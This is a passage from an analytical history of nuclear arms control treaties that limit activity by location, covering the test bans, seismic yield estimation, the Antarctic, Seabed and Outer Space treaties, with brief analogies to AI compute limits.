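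No calculation could determine what chance of being caught would deter a cheat. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American arms control director William Foster doubted that there was an exact formula and added that political judgements came into play. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) likewise treats the figures three and seven as two governments' judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

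A better number of inspections would not necessarily have solved Khrushchev's problem either. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position", which illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. His suspicion of spying also had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country.

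In July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the three environments, which would make the inspection issue irrelevant. Harriman and Britain's Lord Hailsham arrived in Moscow two weeks later and raised the complete ban first, but Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of inspections. The negotiators settled the partial treaty within days. The treaty came in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, relations had improved after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb. It left out underground tests because of the problem of inspection.

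### What Article I bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty needs few definitions. In the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), Article I covers the atmosphere, the area "beyond its limits, including outer space", and water, including territorial waters and the high seas. The treaty doesn't need to define where the atmosphere ends, because explosions are illegal on both sides of that boundary. The only boundary that matters in the 1963 text is the surface of the Earth. Eisenhower's 50-kilometre proposal would have required a boundary at that altitude and a way to tell which side of it a bomb exploded on.

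The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", so a state can't exempt an explosion by claiming a peaceful purpose, such as digging a harbour. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, George Ball, then acting secretary of state, told Kennedy that peaceful explosions had to be included because nobody could distinguish them from weapon tests without additional controls. A second paragraph forbids states to cause, encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere, so a government can't help another country to test on its behalf.

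The treaty contains no article on verification. It allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered the party's supreme interests. Kennedy needed that clause to win Senate approval, largely because of the expected Chinese tests.

Underground explosions are legal unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present" outside the borders of the testing state. An explosion that leaks debris could therefore be legal in the middle of Siberia but illegal near a border, where the wind could carry the debris into another country.

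The treaty's English and Russian texts are equally authentic, but they do not quite match. The Russian text refers to radioactive fallout descending beyond the border, which suggests something settling on the ground. The English text, read literally, forbids any detectable trace. Because instruments were getting better at finding radioactive material, a leak that nobody would have noticed in 1963 could count as a violation ten years later.

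### Leaks across borders

Disputes soon followed. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan, meant to dig a reservoir, threw debris into the air, and monitors detected radioactivity over Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union replied that the explosion had taken place underground and that the amount released was too small to matter. American tests leaked too. In December 1970 the Baneberry test in Nevada opened a fissure and released a large radioactive cloud. The United States stopped testing for about six months and tightened its procedures for sealing explosions.

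The two governments handled such cases mostly through private complaints and better engineering. They did not amend the clause, agree on a permissible amount or ask a court to interpret it. In 1985 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by letting radioactive matter cross its borders, and Soviet officials made the same complaint about American tests, but neither side withdrew. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that there have been no clear cases of violation of the test bans. That is true of deliberate tests in the forbidden environments by the three original parties. It is too generous if it includes venting, because some venting almost certainly violated the treaty's English wording and governments chose to tolerate it.

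The clause still worked in practice, because each leak embarrassed the country responsible and gave it a reason to bury later tests deeper. Both governments could also tolerate each other's leaks, because a leak brought no military advantage.

### Watching the air and the oceans

Monitors had a good record of detecting atmospheric tests before any test ban was signed. American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet bomb in 1949. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, acoustic sensors identified the explosion almost at once, before analysts had any seismic or electromagnetic readings. The instruments were less good at measuring yield, and analysts could only guess that it was about 150 kilotons. This hardly mattered for a ban on all atmospheric explosions, because an explosion of any size would violate it.

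The monitors also had regular practice after 1963, because France and China refused to sign the treaty. Burr and Montford count 50 French atmospheric tests from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s and 22 Chinese ones after the first in October 1964. The Americans could check their equipment, including the Vela satellites, against these known explosions.

Vela satellites detected nuclear explosions in the air by their double flash. The explosion first gives off an intense burst of light. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and briefly hides the fireball, and the light brightens again when the air clears. Very few other things produce this pattern, and every double flash that Vela satellites had recorded before 1979 came from a nuclear explosion.

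On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash somewhere over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. If it was a bomb, it was small, perhaps two or three kilotons. American aircraft searched for debris and found none. A panel of scientists convened by the White House and led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in an unusual way. It concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear and might have come from a tiny meteoroid striking the satellite. Others in the government disagreed, including the Naval Research Laboratory, which thought underwater sound recordings pointed to an explosion. Scientists who returned to the evidence in 2017 and 2018 argued that the flash was a nuclear test, citing traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep, but no government has admitted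 to one.

Suspicion has centred on Israel and South Africa. The UK Foreign Office's list shows that Israel signed in 1963 and South Africa acceded that October, so a test by either would have broken a commitment. The rule was clear, and almost nothing lawful in the ocean could have resembled a bomb, but a single satellite could not rule out a false alarm caused by a fault or accident in its own instrument. It also could not show who was responsible, because the explosion would have been on the high seas rather than at a country's own test site.

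Even so, one disputed flash is not much doubt for a treaty with no inspectors. The United States also had political reasons to leave the question open, since a finding against Israel would have been awkward. A better satellite might have shown whether the flash was a nuclear explosion without making any government more willing to act on the answer.

### One hundred and fifty kilotons

The idea of limiting tests by size predated the 1963 treaty. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which officials took to mean 19 or 20 kilotons. They chose that threshold because they thought they could not adequately monitor smaller explosions. The Soviet Union agreed on condition that smaller tests also stop while scientists worked on detection, but the plan lapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

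When the superpowers returned to the idea in 1974, they had to choose a yield limit. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both delegations were guarded. The Americans expected a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, with the diplomats on their team asking for less and the Pentagon for more. They left the final choice to Nixon and Brezhnev, who chose 150 at their summit. Like the limits in New START, the number had no special prominence.

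The 150-kiloton limit ruled out tests of a size both countries had been conducting. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and about a dozen American ones above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. Three of the Soviet tests exceeded 1.5 megatons. Still, the limit was not hard to accept. Large explosions in Nevada had begun to shake buildings in Las Vegas, and the United States no longer thought it needed tests of several megatons.

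Disagreement over peaceful nuclear explosions nearly wrecked the talks. The Soviet Union wanted to use nuclear charges to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, but inspectors could not tell an explosion's purpose by observing it. The delegates put peaceful explosions into a separate treaty and had to use location to distinguish them from weapon tests, even though the agreement limited tests by yield. Any explosion at a declared test site would count as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere would count as peaceful.

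### Estimating a yield from far away

An explosion's yield is the energy it releases. A seismometer thousands of kilometres away records only how strongly the ground shakes, so an analyst has to convert from magnitude to yield. (A compute limit for AI would present a similar problem, since outsiders would have to infer an amount from indirect signs.) Seismologists use a relation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

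where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the test site. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

Typical values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The values differ because Nevada's rock is softer and the Earth's mantle beneath it is hot and absorbs much of the wave, while Kazakhstan's old, cold, hard rock carries the wave efficiently. A bomb in Kazakhstan therefore registers a higher magnitude than an identical bomb in Nevada.

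Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. The table uses two illustrative margins of error in magnitude, ±0.2 and ±0.1. The smaller margin might be possible after calibration against explosions of known size.

| Assumption | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada values, error of 0.2 | 490 kilotons | 280 to 870 |
| Semipalatinsk values, error of 0.2 | 160 kilotons | 86 to 290 |
| Semipalatinsk values, error of 0.1 | 160 kilotons | 120 to 220 |

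An analyst who applied the Nevada values would report a flagrant violation, with an estimate more than three times the 150-kiloton limit and the whole range above it. The right values would show that the test might have been legal. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of just 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent.

Correcting for geology removes the bias in yield estimates but not the scatter. If a state tested at exactly 150 kilotons every time, an unbiased method would still put about half its tests over the limit. A government that wanted to avoid false accusations would have to wait for an estimate well above 150, perhaps 280 with an error of 0.2, and would then miss some real violations. A bomb's yield was also hard to predict before a test, so the negotiators recorded an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year"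 would be a matter for consultation and not a violation. This was sensible, but it made the limit less exact when monitoring already could not measure yields precisely.

The 1960 proposal would have been easier to check than a limit on yield, because it set the limit in magnitude, which instruments measure, and so needed no conversion. But it would have been less fair, because it would have allowed the United States to test larger bombs in Nevada than the Soviet Union could test in Kazakhstan.

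### From accusation to measurement

To address this uncertainty, the negotiators of 1974 wrote a protocol that required each side to hand over the yields and locations of some past tests, along with details such as the depth of the water table and the porosity of the rock. Seismologists could then have worked out the right values for each site. But the two sides would exchange the data only on ratification, and the Senate did not approve the treaty. From 1976 both governments observed the limit voluntarily, without the data that everyone agreed they needed to check it.

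Newspaper columnists received leaks that the Soviets were cheating, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Government scientists could not refute the charge because the same readings supported estimates above and below 150 kilotons. British seismologists, who allowed better for the hard Soviet rock, got lower estimates. Ifft reports that these "yield wars" lasted for years before experts accepted that the British had been more accurate. He still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States had done so by accident.

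The dispute eased only when each side let the other measure a test at close range. In August 1988 Soviet scientists monitored an explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans monitored one at Semipalatinsk. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortened gave the speed of the shock, which, close to the explosion, depends on the yield.

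A new protocol made this routine. It let each side use the cable method on the other's tests above 50 kilotons, inspect those above 35, and collect readings from three seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. Soviet teams monitored two American tests under it, but Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in 1991 before American teams could monitor any.

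The 1963 ban by environment worked from the first day with equipment that each side already owned. The limit by yield led to more than a decade of accusations, which the two governments resolved by letting foreign technicians drill beside a nuclear weapon. Some of the difference arose because the yield limit covered underground tests, and even a complete ban on those would have needed seismology. But a complete ban would have required the governments to determine only whether a signal was an explosion. Under the yield limit they also had to determine how big the explosion was, and they kept arguing about that.

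Politics also made the yield dispute worse. Ratifying the treaty in 1976 would have released the calibration data and removed most of the bias. Once Gorbachev accepted intrusive verification, demonstrating a technical solution took only about two years. A limit on a measurable quantity can work if both states are willing to help measure it.

### What the line left open

The 1963 treaty moved testing underground but did not stop it. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history took place underground, the great majority of them after the treaty. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but also say it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

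The treaty brought considerable health benefits. A US government study tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. The treaty did much less for arms control. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The heads of the American armed forces accepted the treaty only with promises of continued testing and better monitoring. Until 1993 the United States also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

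The 1963 test ban partly supports the view that states accept limits by place only where they give up little. Atmospheric tests were valuable to both superpowers, but underground tests could replace most of them, though they cost more. The boundary was clear and stable, and the treaty still allowed the activity that mattered most to the weapons designers. It is impossible to know whether holding out for a complete ban would have worked better. The two sides had been unable to agree on inspections for five years, and the most likely alternative was probably more atmospheric tests.

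In 1996 governments negotiated a complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with a network of about 300 sensor stations to detect tests. It has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Restraint on testing therefore depends largely on national moratoriums. By the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country to have announced a nuclear test this century, most recently in September 2017.

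That restraint has become less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and President Putin told Russian officials to prepare proposals on possible tests of their own. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret underground test in June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide such tests. Eisenhower's advisers had worried about the same way of muffling underground explosions, Latter's hole, 67 years earlier. China denied the accusation, and the head of the organisation that runs the sensor network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. No country has openly tested in the atmosphere since China did in 1980.

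## Antarctica and the seabed: limits in places without weapons

No one had nuclear weapons in Antarctica or on the ocean floor when governments agreed to keep them out, whereas the superpowers tested bombs in the atmosphere until the year before they banned such tests. The Antarctic and seabed agreements are therefore good cases for asking whether the limits held because the boundary was clear or because governments had little desire to break them.

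### Washington's reasons

The United States led the Antarctic negotiations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons on the continent, although in Musto's account it knew of no Soviet plan to do so.

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. William Muntean, who led an American inspection team there in 2020, writes in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* that the Antarctic Treaty headed off a growing possibility of violence between those three. Article IV leaves every claim as it stood and forbids new or larger ones. Because the claimants could no longer enforce their claims, they insisted on the bans on military measures and nuclear explosions so that no one could use the land they claimed to threaten their homelands.

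The US government at first regarded the Antarctic Treaty as an isolated case, but Argentina's delegation, which had done the most to get "peaceful" nuclear explosions banned, was delighted to have set a precedent. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, came to share this view. He told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space, and that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere.

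Muntean takes Phleger's testimony to show that the United States intended Antarctica to prepare the way for agreements with Moscow on nuclear testing and surprise attack. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, uses archives in several countries and finds that American officials began by justifying the treaty as a separate matter. Musto's evidence is better, because by the time Phleger testified, he was asking senators to approve the treaty and had reason to make it sound important. The treaty still became a precedent. Diplomats reused its wording for outer space, and both American and Soviet officials cited it when they turned to the seabed.

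### A clear line and a vague rule

The Antarctic Treaty's boundary, "south of 60° South Latitude", is clear, but its ban on military activity is harder to interpret. Article I, in the United Nations text, prohibits "any measures of a military nature", and Muntean argues that the bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests it mentions are not a complete list. The article allows military personnel and equipment for research and "any other peaceful purpose". A naval ship may therefore deliver fuel to a research station, but a combat exercise by the same ship at the ice edge might be illegal. The answer depends on how the ban fits with Article VI, which preserves every state's rights on the high seas within the area.

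Other governments can judge the purpose of an activity only if they know what is happening. Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets observers go anywhere at any time, allows inspection from the air, and requires each party to give advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring. The United States insisted that each country be able to organise inspections alone, because it had found multinational inspection difficult during the Korean War.

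The Soviet Union agreed to inspection in Antarctica while it was resisting inspectors on its own territory in the test ban talks. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, call this a significant breakthrough that paved the way for inspection in later treaties. It may also have been an easy concession. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspectors to protect secrets, and Soviet stations in Antarctica held few of these.

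### What the inspectors found

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964, visiting two Soviet stations. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, instructed his inspectors to bear in mind that every country working in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative.

The Antarctic Treaty's secretariat counted 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020, or about one a year. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections* lists another by Australia in December 2023, so the total is at least 61. One inspection can cover many sites. Britain's eight inspections covered 138.

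Muntean's team saw every part of the South Korean, Italian and Chinese stations it visited in 2020. It found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and no violation of the rule that Antarctica be used only for peaceful purposes. The Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, which the treaty permits. Australian inspectors visited six stations early that year, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020) records that they also had access to all areas. The division's director reported a "high level of compliance" in its *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*.

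Inspectors in Antarctica first aimed to make sure that neither superpower installed ballistic missiles, but they now concentrate on the environment, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*. Governments that admit inspectors do not necessarily want their advice. Nine countries led by Britain once drew general lessons from ten years of visits to more than 50 stations. Some governments objected that having to report how they responded would infringe their sovereignty, and even harmless suggestions, such as installing fire alarms, led to no action.

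The inspection record is good but has gaps. Press and McGee write that inspectors rarely visit many of the facilities and have never reached some, mostly because of cost and weather. The Australians who landed at Russia's Molodezhnaya station in 2020 were the first inspectors on the ground there since 1983. France's Dumont d'Urville station went 28 years between inspections. Countries with territorial claims tend to inspect inside the area they claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else.

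Inspectors usually give some notice for safety reasons. The American team gave about 36 hours in 2020, which is too little time to remove a missile launcher but plenty to switch off a receiver or wipe a computer.

Governments have been worse at notifying each other. The treaty gives decision-making rights to countries that do substantial research in Antarctica. Of the 29 countries with these rights in 2023, only ten had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Hardly any governments report on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it.

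### The ocean floor

In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the seabed for peaceful purposes. *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes two concerns behind the talks that followed: that countries might fight over the resources of the ocean floor, and that they might put military installations there, including nuclear launchers.

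The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have demilitarised the seabed beyond twelve miles from the coast and opened every installation there to reciprocal inspection. The American draft of May would have banned only nuclear weapons there, so that the United States could keep the seabed listening systems it used to track submarines.

The United States also objected that the Soviet inspection clause came from the Outer Space Treaty, and that conditions on the Moon were much simpler. No country had jurisdiction there, whereas the seabed was subject to many national claims and many kinds of activity. The Americans argued that checking the seabed for every type of weapon would be almost impossible, but that nuclear launchers would be easier to detect because they would be large, elaborate and conspicuous to install. A state would also need several of them, since one or two would not be worth the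 risk of breaking the treaty. Other countries could therefore rely on observation, in the American view.

This was a reasonable argument, and according to Musto it was how the United States prevailed. It also suited a government that wanted to keep its own equipment on the seabed. Both motives led to the same position, so the draft alone can't show which mattered more.

The UN General Assembly approved the final text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining.

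### What "emplace" leaves out

The scope of the ban in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971) depends on a few words. States promise not to "emplant or emplace" the banned weapons, or any facility "specifically designed" to store, test or use them. A moving submarine has not emplaced anything, so the treaty did not affect the vessels on which the nuclear powers kept missiles at sea. The text does not address submarines that rest temporarily on the seabed. It permits listening systems and conventional mines, and it might also permit a facility built mainly for another purpose, because such a facility may not count as "specifically designed" for the weapons.

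The treaty also lets a coastal state put nuclear weapons on the seabed in the twelve-mile zone off its own shores. The treaty doesn't apply at all beneath that state's territorial waters, so an ally could put weapons there too without breaking it. In 1971 some countries claimed only three miles of territorial water, which left a belt nine miles wide where only the coastal state could install nuclear weapons. Most countries now claim the full twelve miles, so they no longer have such a belt.

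Article III of the seabed treaty gives states a right to observe, but no automatic right to go inside anything. A state that finds an object with no obvious owner must first ask the countries in the region, and any others that might know, whose it is. If nobody can identify the owner, the state that found the object may inspect it, but must invite the countries in the region to take part. Smaller states doubted that they could check anything on the deep seabed, so the treaty allows them to ask another country for help.

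Review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all endorsed the Seabed Treaty. The first concluded that the treaty's first five years had demonstrated its effectiveness, which was easy to conclude because no country had deployed the weapons it banned.

### Did anyone want to put weapons there?

President Nixon said in March 1969 that an agreement like the Seabed Treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". That is the best answer to critics at the time, who complained that the treaty banned something nobody planned to do. A ban is easiest to agree on at that stage, because once a navy has built launchers and trained crews to maintain them, it has a reason to oppose any treaty that would take them away.

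*A tenger mélyén lapulhat Moszkva legújabb szuperfegyvere* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reports that both superpowers designed launch stations for the deep seabed during the Cold War. According to an American military study, such launchers would be cheap, long-lasting and hard for an enemy to destroy, but it would be difficult to send data to the missiles or test their readiness without revealing their location. Neither country deployed them, and Western analysts attribute this to the technology of the time. The superpowers therefore gave up an option that their engineers had considered but their navies could manage without.

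The history fits both explanations: Antarctica and the seabed could have stayed free of nuclear weapons because their boundaries were clear, or because states had little use for weapons there. To separate the two, we would need a case where a clear boundary covered something states badly wanted, or a vague one covered something they did not want. Minutes of a meeting at which a government dropped a planned deployment because of the treaty would be even better evidence. Musto's archival work documents an American fear of Soviet deployment in Antarctica, but it does not show that the treaty stopped one.

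The exceptions in the two accords offer another kind of test, because the place stays the same while the value of the activity changes.

| Accord | What it leaves free | Who had a use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Ships and submarines exercising high-seas rights south of 60° South | Naval powers |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military transport and personnel in support of science | Countries whose armed forces supply their stations |
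| Seabed Treaty | Submarines carrying nuclear missiles | Nuclear powers |
| Seabed Treaty | Listening systems on the ocean floor | The United States |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons within twelve miles of a state's own coast | Coastal states, at least in principle |

Most of these exceptions made the rule harder to state or to check. The Soviet Union proposed a clearer rule for the seabed, a ban on all military equipment there. This was an all-or-none limit of the kind Schelling described, but the United States rejected it. The scope of the accords seems to have depended more on what states wanted to keep than on clarity.

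The boundary still made the agreements easier to run. Inspectors in Antarctica, for example, never have to argue about whether a hut is inside the treaty area. States gave up few weapons there, but seven governments put their territorial claims on hold.

If the accords lasted because these places had little value, the accords should come under strain as the places become more useful, even though the boundaries have not moved. There are signs of this both in Antarctica and on the seabed.

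### Antennas on the ice

China opened its fifth Antarctic station, Qinling, in February 2024. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới reports that China plans a sixth in Marie Byrd Land, a remote part of West Antarctica (*Trung Quốc chuẩn bị xây trạm nghiên cứu thứ sáu*, 2026). Western suspicion concerns dual-use equipment, which has civilian and military uses. A satellite dish that receives climate data can also receive other data, and navigation satellites guide missiles as well as ships. The Warsaw institute OSW considers Antarctic research facilities important to China's space rivalry with the United States (*Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent*, 2026). La República's *China desafía a EE.UU. con sus cinco bases científicas y una ley* (2026) cites experts who fear that China could use science as cover for satellite monitoring and strategic communications.

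The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Elizabeth Buchanan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points to China's existing satellite ground stations and to its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies develop or supply technology for the armed forces. China's missing reports are also part of the evidence.

However, American inspectors found no military equipment at Qinling in 2020, although China was still building the station then. Tony Press, a former head of the Australian Antarctic Division and co-author of the 2026 paper on transparency, thinks the military worries are exaggerated. He cites the cost of moving people and equipment to such a place, and says the new station is a poor strategic outpost because it will operate only in summer. China's embassy in Canberra says that its activities comply strictly with the treaty system. Other countries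 also have similar equipment. Muntean recommends a closer look at satellite infrastructure in Antarctica, including the American GPS and European Galileo systems as well as Russia's and China's.

More inspections would help less than one might expect. An inspector can see a satellite dish, so the claim by some academics and think tanks that inspectors cannot detect dual-use technology, which Press and McGee report without debating, is too broad. But the inspector can't see where the data go after they leave the station, and Article I allows even military equipment if its purpose is peaceful. This is the problem of distinguishability, and the Antarctic location does not solve it. China may be breaking the treaty with its ground stations, but there is no good public evidence that it is.

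### Missiles on the seabed

In May 2026 the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia may have spent years developing a nuclear-capable missile that it could leave on the ocean floor. The Insider's *Разведка НАТО заподозрила Россию в разработке подводных ядерных ракет* summarises the details. The missile, called Skif, is supposedly a version of Russia's submarine-launched Sineva, with a range of several thousand kilometres. It would sit in a silo or container several hundred metres down and be launched remotely. NATO sources said the ship *Zvezdochka* and the special submarine *Sarov* could install it.

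The reporters studied satellite images, Russian scientific databases and historical documents, and interviewed experts. They also had support from a 2017 statement by Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces, who told Russian media that Skif missiles hidden on the seabed were already in the country's arsenal.

There are good reasons to doubt these reports. The central claims come from unnamed intelligence sources, NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information. Helge Adrians, a German naval officer and researcher, told the broadcasters that such missiles would be hard to neutralise and could save Russia money on submarines, but he also listed currents, silt, power supply and data transmission as serious obstacles. Antena 3's *Putin ar pregăti amplasarea de rachete nucleare pe fundul mării* reports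 his view that these obstacles probably limit large-scale use. The military historian Matthias Uhl thinks such weapons matter more for the fear and uncertainty they cause than for combat. If he is right, Moscow has a reason to let people believe in the missile whether or not it works, and Bondarev's statement is weaker evidence than it looks. A Russian development programme seems plausible, but the claim that a nuclear missile has been deployed on the seabed would need much better proof.

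Even that proof might not show a violation. Origo says the project is meant to place weapons off Russia's own coast, and the treaty would allow them within twelve miles of that coast. An accuser would have to find the container and measure its distance from land. The Americans expected in 1969 that installing launchers would attract attention, and NATO has indeed been following the *Zvezdochka*. But a container on the seabed is harder to find than the 96-metre ship that lowered it.

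### Why the Arctic has no such treaty

People have wanted an Arctic version of the Antarctic Treaty since it was new. An American editorial in late 1959 claimed that such a treaty would make it considerably harder for the superpowers to fire intercontinental missiles at each other. More recently, a former New Zealand disarmament minister called for a nuclear-weapon-free Arctic and said the Antarctic Treaty already provided the model.

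The Arctic comes close to the missing test case, a place with a clear boundary that states care about a great deal. The Arctic Circle is as easy to name as 60° South. But the Arctic includes Russian and American territory, and both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. Musto observes that the Antarctic Treaty preserved a continent that was already demilitarised. To demilitarise the Arctic, governments would have to remove forces from it.

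The Arctic's population alone would not rule out an agreement. In 1967 Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from a densely populated region, though they had no nuclear arsenals of their own to give up. Their diplomats made fun of the Antarctic Treaty for denuclearising an area "of eternal snow".

Existing institutions do not help limit weapons in the Arctic. Eight states and six indigenous organisations cooperate in the Arctic Council, but its mandate excludes military matters. In the Ilulissat Declaration of 2008, five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, said they saw no need for a new comprehensive legal regime for the Arctic Ocean.

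The Arctic is also becoming more valuable as melting ice opens access to sea lanes, oil and gas. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Crown Jewel in Peril* (2026) describes Russia's plans to profit from Arctic trade and its growing military presence there. Copying the Antarctic Treaty would not restrict the most important weapons, because much of the Arctic is open sea, where submarines could keep patrolling under a clause like the treaty's Article VI.

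## Outer space: one ban concluded, later ones not

In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit without giving anyone the right to look inside a satellite. Over the next two decades they tried several times to limit anti-satellite weapons, which damage or destroy other countries' satellites, and failed each time. Space is therefore a better test than Antarctica or the Arctic of whether a clear location is enough to produce a limit, because the place stayed the same while the prospects for agreement changed. If location were enough, the later talks should have had about as good a chance as the first.

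### What Article IV covers

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them elsewhere in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but that rule does not cover the space between the Earth and the Moon, as Ground Based Space Matters' *The Outer Space Treaty's Constraints on Certain Military Activities* (2023) points out. A state may therefore put conventional weapons in orbit, as well as satellites for military reconnaissance, communications and navigation.

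The treaty's text gives little support for reading it as a ban on every kind of weapon in space. If it banned them all, the drafters would have had no reason to single out weapons of mass destruction. According to the Arms Control Association, some analysts still infer a full ban from the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes.

The treaty does not define where space begins. A United Nations committee has discussed the question since the 1960s without agreeing on an answer. Many engineers put the boundary at 100 kilometres, while the US armed forces have awarded astronaut wings for flights above 50 miles, or about 80 kilometres. The United States has long maintained that a definition is unnecessary. In 1976 several equatorial countries used the lack of a definition to claim the stretches of orbit 36,000 kilometres above their territory, where communications satellites hover, but other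 governments ignored the claims.

The gap has not harmed the nuclear ban, because Article IV refers to objects in orbit, and air resistance would bring down a satellite almost at once at either of the disputed heights. A ban above a fixed height would have been worse, because it would have outlawed the main weapons of both superpowers, intercontinental missiles, which climb to about 800 miles on the way to their targets.

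### Why nobody inspects satellites

The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban, because orbital bombs would have been poor weapons. In July 1963, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union could launch one or a few at any time for about $50 million each (US State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63*, 1963). But the agencies expected the bombs to land about five to ten nautical miles off target, and a satellite can attack only what lies near its path. To strike 10 to 25 American targets within an hour or two, the Soviet Union would have needed 80 to 200 weapons in orbit, or about eight for each target. Even a cruder force of 10 to 25 weapons would have cost more than five times as much over five years as the same number of large missiles in hardened silos.

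The agencies saw a political use for such a bomb, because one passing overhead might frighten people in a way that missiles did not. They still put the chance of a near-term Soviet launch at less than even.

The United States had already ruled out orbital bombs. In 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the country had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit, according to a National Reconnaissance Office document that quotes him. A UN resolution the next year recorded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union intended to do so. The resolution was not legally binding, so the United States did not have to verify compliance. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the Soviet Union agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch.

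A binding treaty made verification more important, and in December 1966 the Johnson administration explained why it could manage without inspectors. It argued that one bomb in orbit would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful orbital force would involve so many weapons and so much supporting activity that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

This was a judgement about a large force. Other documents The Space Review found show less confidence about single satellites. A memo from February 1967 said the United States could easily detect satellites in low orbits but might be unable to identify a disguised weapon. Another said a small number of bombs could go into orbit undetected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had complained in September 1966 that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in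 orbit, though they accepted the treaty. American officials accepted these limits because they thought the violations they might miss would not matter.

American officials also had secrets to protect. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), they considered inspecting launches but worried that the Soviet Union would then ask to inspect the launches of American reconnaissance satellites. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

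Government lawyers later argued that the treaty implied a limited right to inspect satellites visually. They reasoned that viewing a satellite from a nearby spacecraft would not interfere with it, and that a bomb in orbit would not be protected as a peaceful activity. But such inspections might not be practical. NASA, the American space agency, pointed out that the owner might have booby-trapped the satellite.

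### A dispute over the word "orbit"

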